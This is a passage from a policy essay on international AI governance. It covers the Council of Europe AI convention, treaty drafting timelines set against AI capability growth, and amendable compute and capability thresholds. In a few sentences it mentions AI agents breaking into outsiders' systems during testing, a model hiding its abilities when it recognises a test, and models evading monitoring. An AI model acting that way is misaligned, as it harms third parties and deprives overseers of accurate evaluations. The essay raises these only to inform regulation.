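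The Council of Europe could have closed the meetings and still published each draft promptly for comment. Closed drafting is common once negotiations begin, and governments bargain more freely in private. Instead of the Council, Statewatch published the first draft, after American delegates reportedly opposed its release. Outsiders therefore had trouble finding out which governments wanted to weaken the rules on companies, the most important dispute in the talks.

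### Private companies

CAHAI's elements would have covered the development, design and use of AI "irrespective of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". But Article 3 of the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature that September, requires states to apply the treaty only to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, states need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose.

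Each state chooses how to do this and declares its choice. It may apply the convention's main obligations to companies, or it may take "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report adds that these measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary. A state that regulates its developers and a state that relies mostly on developers' promises can therefore both comply.

Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's different treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. Human rights treaties have traditionally placed duties on states, so some difference was likely. But American pressure probably explains more than the setting does, because CAHAI worked in the same organisation and still recommended covering both. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) warned that the United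 States might succeed in weakening the whole treaty. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* reports that in the final round the United States wanted to leave private companies out, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain.

The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote, but they had influence because other governments wanted their signatures. At Rome, by contrast, the majority accepted that the United States might stay out.

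### National security

CAHAI could not address national defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it. On national security and "dual use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses, the experts recommended only that the issue "should be further considered". *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI* reports that Francesca Fanucci, a civil society lawyer, called it "particularly worrisome" that states could decide whether to include dual-use AI.

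The negotiators filled the gap with an exemption that lets a state choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. These activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, the exemption applies whatever type of organisation carries out the activity, so it can cover a private company working for an intelligence agency. The convention still covers a dual-use system to the extent that its intended uses are unrelated to national security.

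In a letter that appears in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, hundreds of experts and organisations had asked negotiators to treat companies and governments equally and to reject blanket security exemptions. The final security exemption has conditions, so it is not quite blanket, but each government will largely judge for itself what its security requires.

### Signatures and entry into force

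The convention had 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, which it did on 15 May 2026.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, including three from member states. If all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. China could join only after the treaty entered into force, and only if every existing party consented.

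Three signatories have declared how they will deal with companies. Norway will apply the main obligations to them, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratify.

The concessions to the United States have so far secured its signature but not its ratification. Defenders of the compromise can reply that signatories may still ratify, and that a state such as Norway is free to go further. But the states that wanted a stronger text gave up a common rule for companies, and the weaker text does not yet bind the United States or its three supporters.

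### What the convention does not do for frontier AI

The convention does not mention general-purpose models, compute thresholds or dangerous capabilities. It sets no limit on training and creates no international inspections. Governments must require tests before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". They must exchange information about serious risks "as appropriate", with no deadline and no definition of an incident.

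Research and development are mostly exempt until a system becomes available for use. This is a serious gap, because a frontier model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. The exemption doesn't apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it might not protect a company whose AI agents broke into outsiders' systems during a test. Even then, governments could choose how to address the risk. It is also unclear from the text whether a model used only by the developer's staff counts as "available".

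CAHAI suggested that a treaty should allow bans or moratoriums on unacceptable uses of AI, and that states should consider the same for some research. Article 16 of the convention requires each government only to assess whether certain uses need a ban. Neither committee set out to regulate frontier models. CAHAI deliberately avoided technical parameters, and the convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. But a government that wanted binding rules on frontier training would have to negotiate nearly all of them from scratch.

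### Checking an expert draft on arrival

The body that receives an expert draft should first look for questions of scope that the experts left unresolved. Phrases such as "should be further considered" often mean that the experts could not agree. The CCW elements of September 2026, for instance, leave open whether they will lead to a binding instrument. The receiving body could send such a question back and ask for two or three drafted options, with an explanation of whom each would cover. For a rule on AI incidents, one option might include models that a company runs for its country's armed forces, and another might exclude them.

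It should then list every term that a duty depends on and check that the draft defines it. CAHAI named six terms that a treaty should define at a minimum, including "AI provider" and "unlawful harm", but left the definitions to others. The final convention defines only "artificial intelligence system", with wording from the OECD. A conference can leave details to a later body if it sets a deadline, as the Rome conference did. But the conference should define "serious incident" itself, because otherwise governments would be accepting a duty without knowing when it applied.

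Provisions that only the experts wanted are harder to spot, since a clean text does not show who supported each paragraph. CAHAI recommended protection for whistle-blowers and a right to choose a human instead of an AI system in some decisions, but neither is in the convention. The receiving body should ask the experts which governments backed each provision, and ask ministries to comment on those that no government backed. It may still decide to keep them. It should also ask what the experts left out because they expected governments to refuse. If the experts had been asked this in 1994, the draft statute for the International Criminal Court might have let the prosecutor open cases without a referral, a power diplomats agreed to in 1998.

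## How long expert stages take compared with AI progress

The Council of Europe spent four and a half years on an AI convention that does not mention frontier models, and most weapons treaties have taken longer. Comparisons can mislead because people measure from different starting points to different end points. The well-known figure of 14 months for the landmine ban, for example, covers the time from Lloyd Axworthy's speech to the signing ceremony. In the table below, each count starts in the month experts first met in the process that led to the treaty and ends in the month states adopted the text.

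| Instrument | First expert meeting | Text adopted | Months | Time in meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 Protocols | March 1971 | June 1977 | 75 | About 7 weeks for government experts and 36 for diplomats |
| CCW | September 1974 | October 1980 | 73 | About 8 weeks for experts and 7 for diplomats, plus preparatory meetings |
| Blinding lasers | June 1989 | October 1995 | 76 | 11 days for experts and four half-days at the review conference |
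| Landmines | February 1997 | September 1997 | 7 | 5 days for experts and less than three weeks in Oslo, plus the Brussels conference |
| Rome Statute | Mid-1990 | July 1998 | About 96 | About 20 weeks from 1996 onwards, after the International Law Commission's sessions |
| Council of Europe convention | November 2019 | May 2024 | 54 | Sessions of a few days each, in two successive committees |
| Autonomous weapons | May 2014 | Unfinished | 151 so far | 30 formal days from 2024 to 2026, plus earlier sessions |

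Four of the six finished texts took between six and eight years. The seven-month figure for landmines somewhat understates the time needed, because the CCW's parties had already argued about mines for years. The figure for the Rome Statute would fall to 39 months if the count started in April 1995, when government delegates first discussed the lawyers' draft.

Experts and diplomats spent little of this time in meetings. For the 1977 Protocols, the meetings listed in the table add up to 43 weeks, about 13% of the total time. Held back to back, they would have taken ten months.

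Some of the waiting was useful. The ICRC wrote complete drafts between its two sessions of government experts, and ministries need time to read a text before they can issue instructions. Some of the waiting happened only because the diplomats of the 1970s met once a year. On lasers, the experts finished in April 1991, but it took two years for France to request a review conference and two more for the United States to change its policy. A convener can fairly easily schedule meetings more often, but it has much less control over how quickly ministries read, and almost none over when a major power changes its position.

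### How far AI models advance in the meantime

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for the best public models. Most of the tasks involve software.

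At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months, or about four doublings in 14 months, seven in 24 and 20 in 72. But the rate has changed before. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 196 days for the whole record. Projections over long periods therefore depend heavily on which rate is used.

| Period | About as long as | Growth if doubling takes 196 days | 131 days | 3.6 months |
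|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | The landmine talks | 2-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold |
| 14 months | Axworthy's speech to the signing | 4.5-fold | 10-fold | 15-fold |
| 24 months | The CCW's new mandate | 13-fold | 48-fold | 100-fold |
| 72 months | The talks that produced the CCW | 2,300-fold | 110,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

The last row should not be taken literally, because a million times 27 hours is about 14,000 years of full-time work, and nobody has a task that long to give a model. Even the 100-fold growth in the row above would mean tasks of about 2,700 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Evaluators would struggle to find enough tasks that long, or people to attempt them for comparison.

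Today's models are already difficult to measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that estimates of a single model's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. One difficulty is that METR has to estimate how long each task takes a person, sometimes from only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

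A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

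The tasks behind METR's chart are also tidier than most work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on the chart greatly overestimate what AI can do inside companies, where tasks are messier and success is harder to define. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also points to a large gap. In October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of a few hours for that kind of work. But the figure had been 23% in March, so even on messy tasks the success rate doubled in seven months, as long as it took to negotiate the landmine treaty.

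Progress is also uneven across subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work. A treaty on biological risks would therefore need evidence from biology.

The error could also go the other way, because AI models increasingly help to develop their successors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, another leading American developer, and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of this help. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of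 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

These disputes matter less to someone planning an expert stage than to a forecaster. Even at the slowest of the three rates, the horizon would grow 13-fold during a two-year mandate, so experts should expect the models to be considerably more capable at the end of their work than at the start. The experts should not base a treaty on any particular number for 2032.

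### Why a longer horizon is not a proportional rise in danger

A model with a 100-hour horizon is not ten times as dangerous as one with a 10-hour horizon. Suppose a cyberattack would take a specialist 20 hours. A model whose horizon grows from 10 hours to 30 may become able to carry it out, which is a serious change. Growth from 30 hours to 90 adds much less to the danger of that attack, though it may make longer and more complicated attacks possible.

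Danger also depends on things the time horizon does not measure. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skills. The developer may have added effective safeguards, and defenders may use the same model to fix the flaws an attacker would exploit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that a benchmark can show which of two models is better but not how many times better. A small increase in score can reflect a large increase in real ability, or the reverse.

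Supporters of fast action cannot infer a 100-fold rise in risk from a 100-fold rise in the horizon, and opponents cannot treat a modest rise in a score as proof that little has changed.

### A test overtaken in five months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize foundation released it on 25 March (ARC Prize, 2026), humans scored 100% and the leading AI models 0.26%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests.

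The CCW's experts on autonomous weapons held a session in March and did not meet formally again until 31 August. Their chairman's revised draft came out on the same day as GPT-6 Astra's results.

Suppose an expert group on frontier AI had met that April and proposed special duties for any model that scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3. The limit would have seemed comfortably distant. By September, GPT-6 Astra would have been below it with one setup and far above it with the other, and the text would have given no answer unless the experts had specified which to use. (ARC Prize does not regard a top score as proof of general intelligence, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes, because its puzzles leave out much of the complexity of the real world.)

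### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has shown that experts can write detailed rules for frontier AI in less than a year. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair four working groups and invited interested parties to take part. The opening meeting on 30 September 2024 had nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

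The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The first draft appeared on 14 November, six and a half weeks after the opening, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. A second followed on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July, a little over nine months after the opening. The Code contains twelve commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

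The speed made it harder for participants to contribute. They generally had two weeks to send written comments on a draft. They had a little longer for the second, but that period ran over Christmas and ended on 15 January, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Only ten preselected people could speak at each working group meeting, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. Everyone else could type questions into an online form or fill in a questionnaire. A small organisation with one person working on AI would have struggled to study a long draft and reply in time.

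IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports complaints about the process from both sides of the regulatory debate. The third draft drew so much criticism that drafting paused, and the organisers consulted AI model providers again before the final version. They had meant to finish by May, but the Code came out 23 days before the AI Act's duties for these models began to apply. This left companies little time to prepare, although providers of models already on the market had two more years to comply.

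Diplomats cannot simply copy this timetable. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with duties already in the AI Act. Those duties would have applied even if the experts had failed to agree, so companies had a reason to want a workable code. If treaty talks fail, everyone is usually free to continue as before.

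The EU had also settled the most political questions earlier. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so 51 months passed between the proposal and the Code, almost as long as the Council of Europe needed for its convention. Once a legislature has decided that there will be rules and whom they will bind, experts can fill in the details quickly, in this case in nine months.

### Is the expert stage too slow to use?

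Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer told reporters after the November talks on autonomous weapons that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Jamaica Gleaner. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, but the CCW's parties did not meet that goal. If talks on frontier AI went the same way, experts would keep describing models that were no longer in use.

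Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, in 2027. If he is right, even a treaty negotiated as quickly as the one on landmines may come too late, and governments would need national emergency measures. But Mother Jones reports that most people in the AI safety community still think the most extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. That would leave enough time for a process as long as the one on landmines, but not for one as long as the Rome Statute's.

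Dropping the expert stage would also save less time than its critics suggest. That stage took up only about a third of the time spent on the 1977 Protocols and on the laser ban. Without experts, the diplomats would still have to settle the same technical questions, with less time and more people in the room.

### How much compression is possible?

The CCW's experts spread their last 30 formal meeting days over about two and a half years. They could have fit those days into three two-week sessions, two months apart, and finished in under six months. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon roughly triples in six months and grows about 300-fold in two and a half years.

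The main obstacle is the time governments need to read drafts. Russia's request to see the draft report nearly three months before the final session may have been partly tactical, but smaller governments also need time and have fewer staff. A convener could help by circulating drafts in several languages, paying for advisers and setting the dates a year ahead. Even then, two months between sessions seems close to the minimum if the experts want instructions that their governments will stand by.

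Shortening the timetable also works better when someone has the power to settle disagreements. The landmine conference could have voted, and the EU's chairs drafted for a Commission that had a law to apply. In a body that decides by consensus, a shorter timetable may only bring deadlock sooner. That has some value, because supporters who learn after six months that one state will block everything can take their draft elsewhere. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons are still deciding whether to do that after twelve years.

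### Does slowness buy acceptance?

Defenders of long processes argue that governments accept rules they had time to understand and shape. The second session of government experts, in 1972, is good evidence for this, since nearly twice as many states took part as in the first.

However, the time a treaty takes is a poor guide to how widely states accept it. The landmine treaty was signed by 121 governments soon after seven months of talks. The Council of Europe's convention took 54 months, and more than two years after its adoption it had 21 signatories and one ratification. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because far fewer states negotiated the convention. The Rome Statute took about eight years, and the United States and China still voted against it.

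The United States, Russia and China all joined the CCW and its laser protocol, each of which took about six years of talks. But they could have blocked both texts, and that probably mattered more to their joining than how long the talks took.

A year of delay also matters more for frontier AI than it did for the law of war. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. A convener might reasonably accept that delay to bring in China or to give forty more governments time to study a draft, but not because the next annual conference is eleven months away.

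The right speed also depends on the rule. Experts could probably prepare a duty to report serious incidents in six to nine months. A limit on training would take longer, and its drafters would have to assume that any threshold would need changing soon after adoption.

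## Drafting rules that can be updated after adoption

Negotiators who expect a threshold to go out of date can write the treaty so that parties can change the number without an ordinary amendment. These amendments are slow because governments have to adopt and ratify them like a new treaty, and each one usually binds only the states that ratify it. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, for example, amendments took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted them, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances.

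Drafters have to decide which parts of a treaty should be hard to change. Governments will usually want these to include the treaty's purpose and their own basic duties. Numbers, lists and test methods are better suited to a quicker amendment procedure.

### Wording that ages slowly

Some rules need few updates because they describe an effect instead of a technique. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, unless it is for a permitted purpose. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the treaty's lists of chemicals. It was still a prohibited weapon, because the lists mainly determine what governments must declare and open to inspection.

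A rule on "large language models" would not cover new systems if developers moved to another design, but a rule on any AI system that enables an untrained person to make a biological weapon still would. Demonstrating that effect is harder than checking a reported number, however, so a broad rule of this kind usually needs a list or a threshold beside it. The invented duty to report serious incidents would also still work after a change in design, because it depends on deaths, injuries and damage, whatever model caused them.

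A framework convention leaves more of the detail for later. According to Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, states first accept loose obligations and then make them specific in protocols. The best-known success is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 mainly committed states to research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on ozone-depleting chemicals 30 months later.

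The second step may never come, or may produce very little. Villalobos and Maas warn that a framework convention on AI could be as ineffective as many earlier ones. They recommend a hybrid convention with a wide scope but specific obligations from the start on subjects where states already agree. Incident reporting might be one of those subjects, while limits on training could be left to a protocol. A protocol is still a new treaty, though, and binds only the states that accept it. The framework model therefore suits problems that governments do not yet understand, but not a number that needs changing every year.

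Such numbers belong in a technical annex. An annex can also refer to other bodies' standards, as Annex I of the 1977 Protocol I does for medical aircraft. The amended text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Annex I to the Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1996), lets these aircraft identify themselves with a radar system specified in an international aviation standard "as amended from time to time". When aviation officials update the standard, the new version applies under the annex without a vote. An AI treaty could refer to a testing standard in the same way, but whoever updated the standard would then in effect be changing the treaty.

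### Four quicker procedures

Annex I to Protocol I describes the identity cards, lights and radio signals that help armies recognise medical staff and transports. *Revision of Annex I to Protocol I* (1983) quotes Article 98 of the protocol, the rule for reviewing the annex. The ICRC must consult the parties at intervals of at least four years and may then propose a meeting of technical experts. One-third of the parties can stop the meeting by objecting within six months, and one-third can also demand a meeting at any time. Amendments need the approval of two-thirds of the parties taking part, and then count as accepted after a year unless one-third of all parties reject them.

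The ICRC began the procedure in 1989, and the experts met in Geneva in August 1990. Switzerland, the depositary, asked the parties for their views in writing, and more than the required two-thirds approved. Fewer than the required one-third objected within the year allowed, and the amendments took effect on 1 March 1994, according to a note from the Swiss Government.

Sweden refused the two new articles on light and radio signals because its engineers had found that the blue glass domes on aircraft lights absorbed more heat than domes of other colours. Some had also shattered during field experiments in the extreme cold at high altitude. Sweden could refuse these articles without delaying the rest.

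The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to assess, at least every four years, whether their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals are still adequate. Panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics report to them first. Any party can then propose an adjustment, which the secretariat circulates six months before the meeting that will decide on it. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The adjustment binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

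In September 2007 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the developing countries' phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerant chemicals, from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment. The change took effect in May 2008. The procedure can only tighten or loosen controls on chemicals already in the protocol, so adding a new group requires a full amendment. In October 2016 the parties agreed on an amendment for HFCs, another group of refrigerants, and it took effect in January 2019 only for the states that had ratified it.

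**The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.** The lists of chemicals, or schedules, have their own timetable:

1. A party sends its proposal to the director-general of the treaty organisation, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the parties have approved it.
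4. If any party objects, the annual conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
5. An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after the director-general announces it.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules after the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. Russia made a rival proposal. The Council recommended the three countries' version in January 2019, but an objection sent the matter to the conference, which approved additions based on both proposals by consensus that November. They took effect in June 2020 and were the first changes to the schedules since the convention entered into force in 1997.

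**Tacit acceptance at sea.** The 1974 convention on safety at sea treats silence as acceptance for most changes to its technical annex, reversing the rule that had defeated amendments to its predecessor. Governments adopt a change by a two-thirds vote and set a date, at least a year ahead, when it will count as accepted. The change fails only if, before that date, objections come from more than one-third of the parties or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect six months after that date for every party except those that objected. In December 2002, 15 months after the September 11 attacks, governments used this procedure to adopt a security code for ships and ports, which took effect in July 2004.

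| Procedure | Who can block a change | Can one state opt out? | Time taken in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 98 | One-third of the parties | Yes | 43 months from the experts' meeting |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | More than one-third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | No, short of leaving the protocol | 8 months from the decision |
| Chemical weapons schedules | More than one-third of those voting, if an objection forces a vote | No, short of leaving the convention | 17 months from the Council's recommendation |
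| Tacit acceptance at sea | More than one-third of the parties, or owners of half the world's tonnage | Yes | 19 months from adoption |

The times have different starting points, so they show only roughly which procedure is fastest. None of the four procedures lets a single state veto a change for everyone else, whereas the CCW does. A state also cannot hold up a change by doing nothing, whereas in ordinary ratification a government that forgets or delays has the same effect as one that refuses.

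### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

In July 2026 the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), which proposes a narrow treaty on extreme AI risks. The treaty's binding rules would apply only to models that exceed a training compute threshold, set between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, and have demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. That threshold is 10 to 100 times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

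The idea comes from banking. After 2008, regulators agreed on common standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system. They identify those banks by size and by judgments about factors such as how connected and replaceable they are. Stauffacher expects computation to become a weaker guide to capability, so he wants the UN's scientific panel to review the computation figure at fixed intervals.

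By December the 10^26 figure already looked too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that these include systems that set new performance records. Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. But because the proposal requires both conditions, the rules would not cover a model below 10^26, however dangerous it was.

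Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible than if it mainly burdened those competitors.

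Even a well-chosen figure would not last, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and related it to training computation:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is the capability score, *F* is the number of operations, *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same *C* with exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computation. The central estimates were 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, which gives a factor of about six.

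The value of *k* came from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and each family gives a different one. The table shows how much computation it would take to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Llama 2) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
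| 20-fold (Llama 3.1) | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

Ho and colleagues doubt the Llama 3.1 figure, and their full range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain. At the central rate, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 FLOP to train in about 15 months. Lowering the threshold tenfold, as Anthropic suggests, would therefore keep equally capable models covered for a little over a year longer.

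How quickly a treaty can be amended now matters a great deal. The computation needed for a given capability would fall about threefold over the eight months that the 2007 ozone adjustment took, about 600-fold over the 43 months that Annex I took, and about 1,300-fold over the four years between the Montreal Protocol's assessments. A frontier AI treaty that copied the ozone panels would need them to report at least once a year.

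Regulators would also have to watch more places as the threshold fell. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion of Anthropic's disclosure, worries that computing clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replies that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities need, and guesses that the strongest models still take more than 10^26 operations. These are guesses by outsiders, but the arithmetic supports the worry, because any threshold that falls sixfold a year will eventually reach machines that many universities and companies own.

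Two other measures might last longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Lower loss is better, and the measure reflects gains from more efficient algorithms. But it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model first. Companies also measure loss on different text, which makes their figures hard to compare.

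*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes restricting all the computation a company spends on making its models more capable. Companies then couldn't avoid the restriction by splitting one large training run into several small ones. They would have a strong reason to relabel capabilities work as safety research or product development, so the proposed definition includes doubtful cases. Inspectors would need to see far more of a company's activities than they would to check the size of one training run.

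### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold does not go out of date in this way, because it covers a model that can help a novice make a pathogen whether the model took 10^26 operations to train or 10^23. It also applies equally to American, Chinese and open models. But the ability is difficult to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one method in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model adds.

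Such tests take time and people, and a test with few attempts is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model fails a dangerous task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. It would have to fail about 300 times in a row before evaluators could put the rate below 1%. An attacker with a stolen copy can keep trying, so a treaty should specify the number of attempts as well as the pass mark.

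Test results also depend on the setup, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Ho and colleagues warn that test conditions often differ from real use. A model that recognises a test may also hide what it can do, but this wouldn't affect whether it meets a compute threshold.

The two thresholds work better in sequence than when a model must meet both before any duty applies. The compute threshold can determine which models a developer must test, and the test results can determine what else the developer must do. The compute threshold can then be low, since crossing it leads only to a test. A government should also be able to require tests below the threshold if it has evidence of danger. Anthropic proposes combining tests of finished models with checks on whether they can evade monitoring and on how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would work inside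 the companies. This approach would be harder to cheat than a single number, though writing it into an annex would be much more difficult.

The experts could also use capability scores to decide when to meet. Ho and colleagues tested their index on artificial data and found that it usually took two or three months to detect a doubling in the pace of progress. But when the pace had not changed, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. It is good enough for calling an extra meeting, but much too unreliable for tightening a rule automatically.

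### Deciding when a restriction ends

Governments that accept a limit on training will want to know how they can exit it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for an answer in arms control and environmental treaties, including those on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None specified the conditions under which its restrictions would have achieved their purpose. Their exit provisions mostly covered states that wanted to leave early.

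The paper assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computation used to train a model, and that some states with weaker AI have not joined. It compares possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria, in order of importance: whether the condition reflects the real danger, whether it leaves states enough control, whether they can verify it, and whether it has worked before.

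The easiest conditions to verify for lifting the cap are poor measures of the danger. The end of a fixed period is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer by then, and companies can spend the last year preparing to race. A period without serious incidents is evidence only about the safety of the models that the cap allowed, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety research and in society's defences would be the best measure, but researchers do not agree on how much is enough.

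Finke therefore recommends starting the cap before the parties have agreed on exit conditions. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, any party could withdraw with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a party that saw an outsider start building would have time to react.

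This is a sensible way to begin without a complete answer, but a state that wanted the cap to end could refuse every proposal and wait for it to expire. It would be safer to continue the cap for two years unless the parties agreed otherwise, though fewer states might then sign. Four months' notice also gives the remaining parties little time to persuade a major power to stay.

If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, a developer could get about 7,800 times as much from each operation after five years as at the start. Finke acknowledges that a cap on computation would not stop progress. The cap might slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need computation for experiments, but a fixed cap would still become looser every year without a vote to relax it. Exit conditions would then matter less than a procedure for lowering the cap.

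### Would states let experts change the rules?

Sceptics doubt that governments would let a panel of specialists change what they had agreed to. An expert council on AI would have to weigh risks such as mass unemployment and rogue systems against each other. Finke points out that governments may weigh such risks differently or be more or less cautious than the council. They may then see its decisions as a loss of sovereignty and refuse to join. Legislatures similarly worry about changes they never approved. In 2006 a US appeals court held that certain decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties were not law enforceable in American courts, partly because treating them as law would raise constitutional problems about delegating power to an international body.

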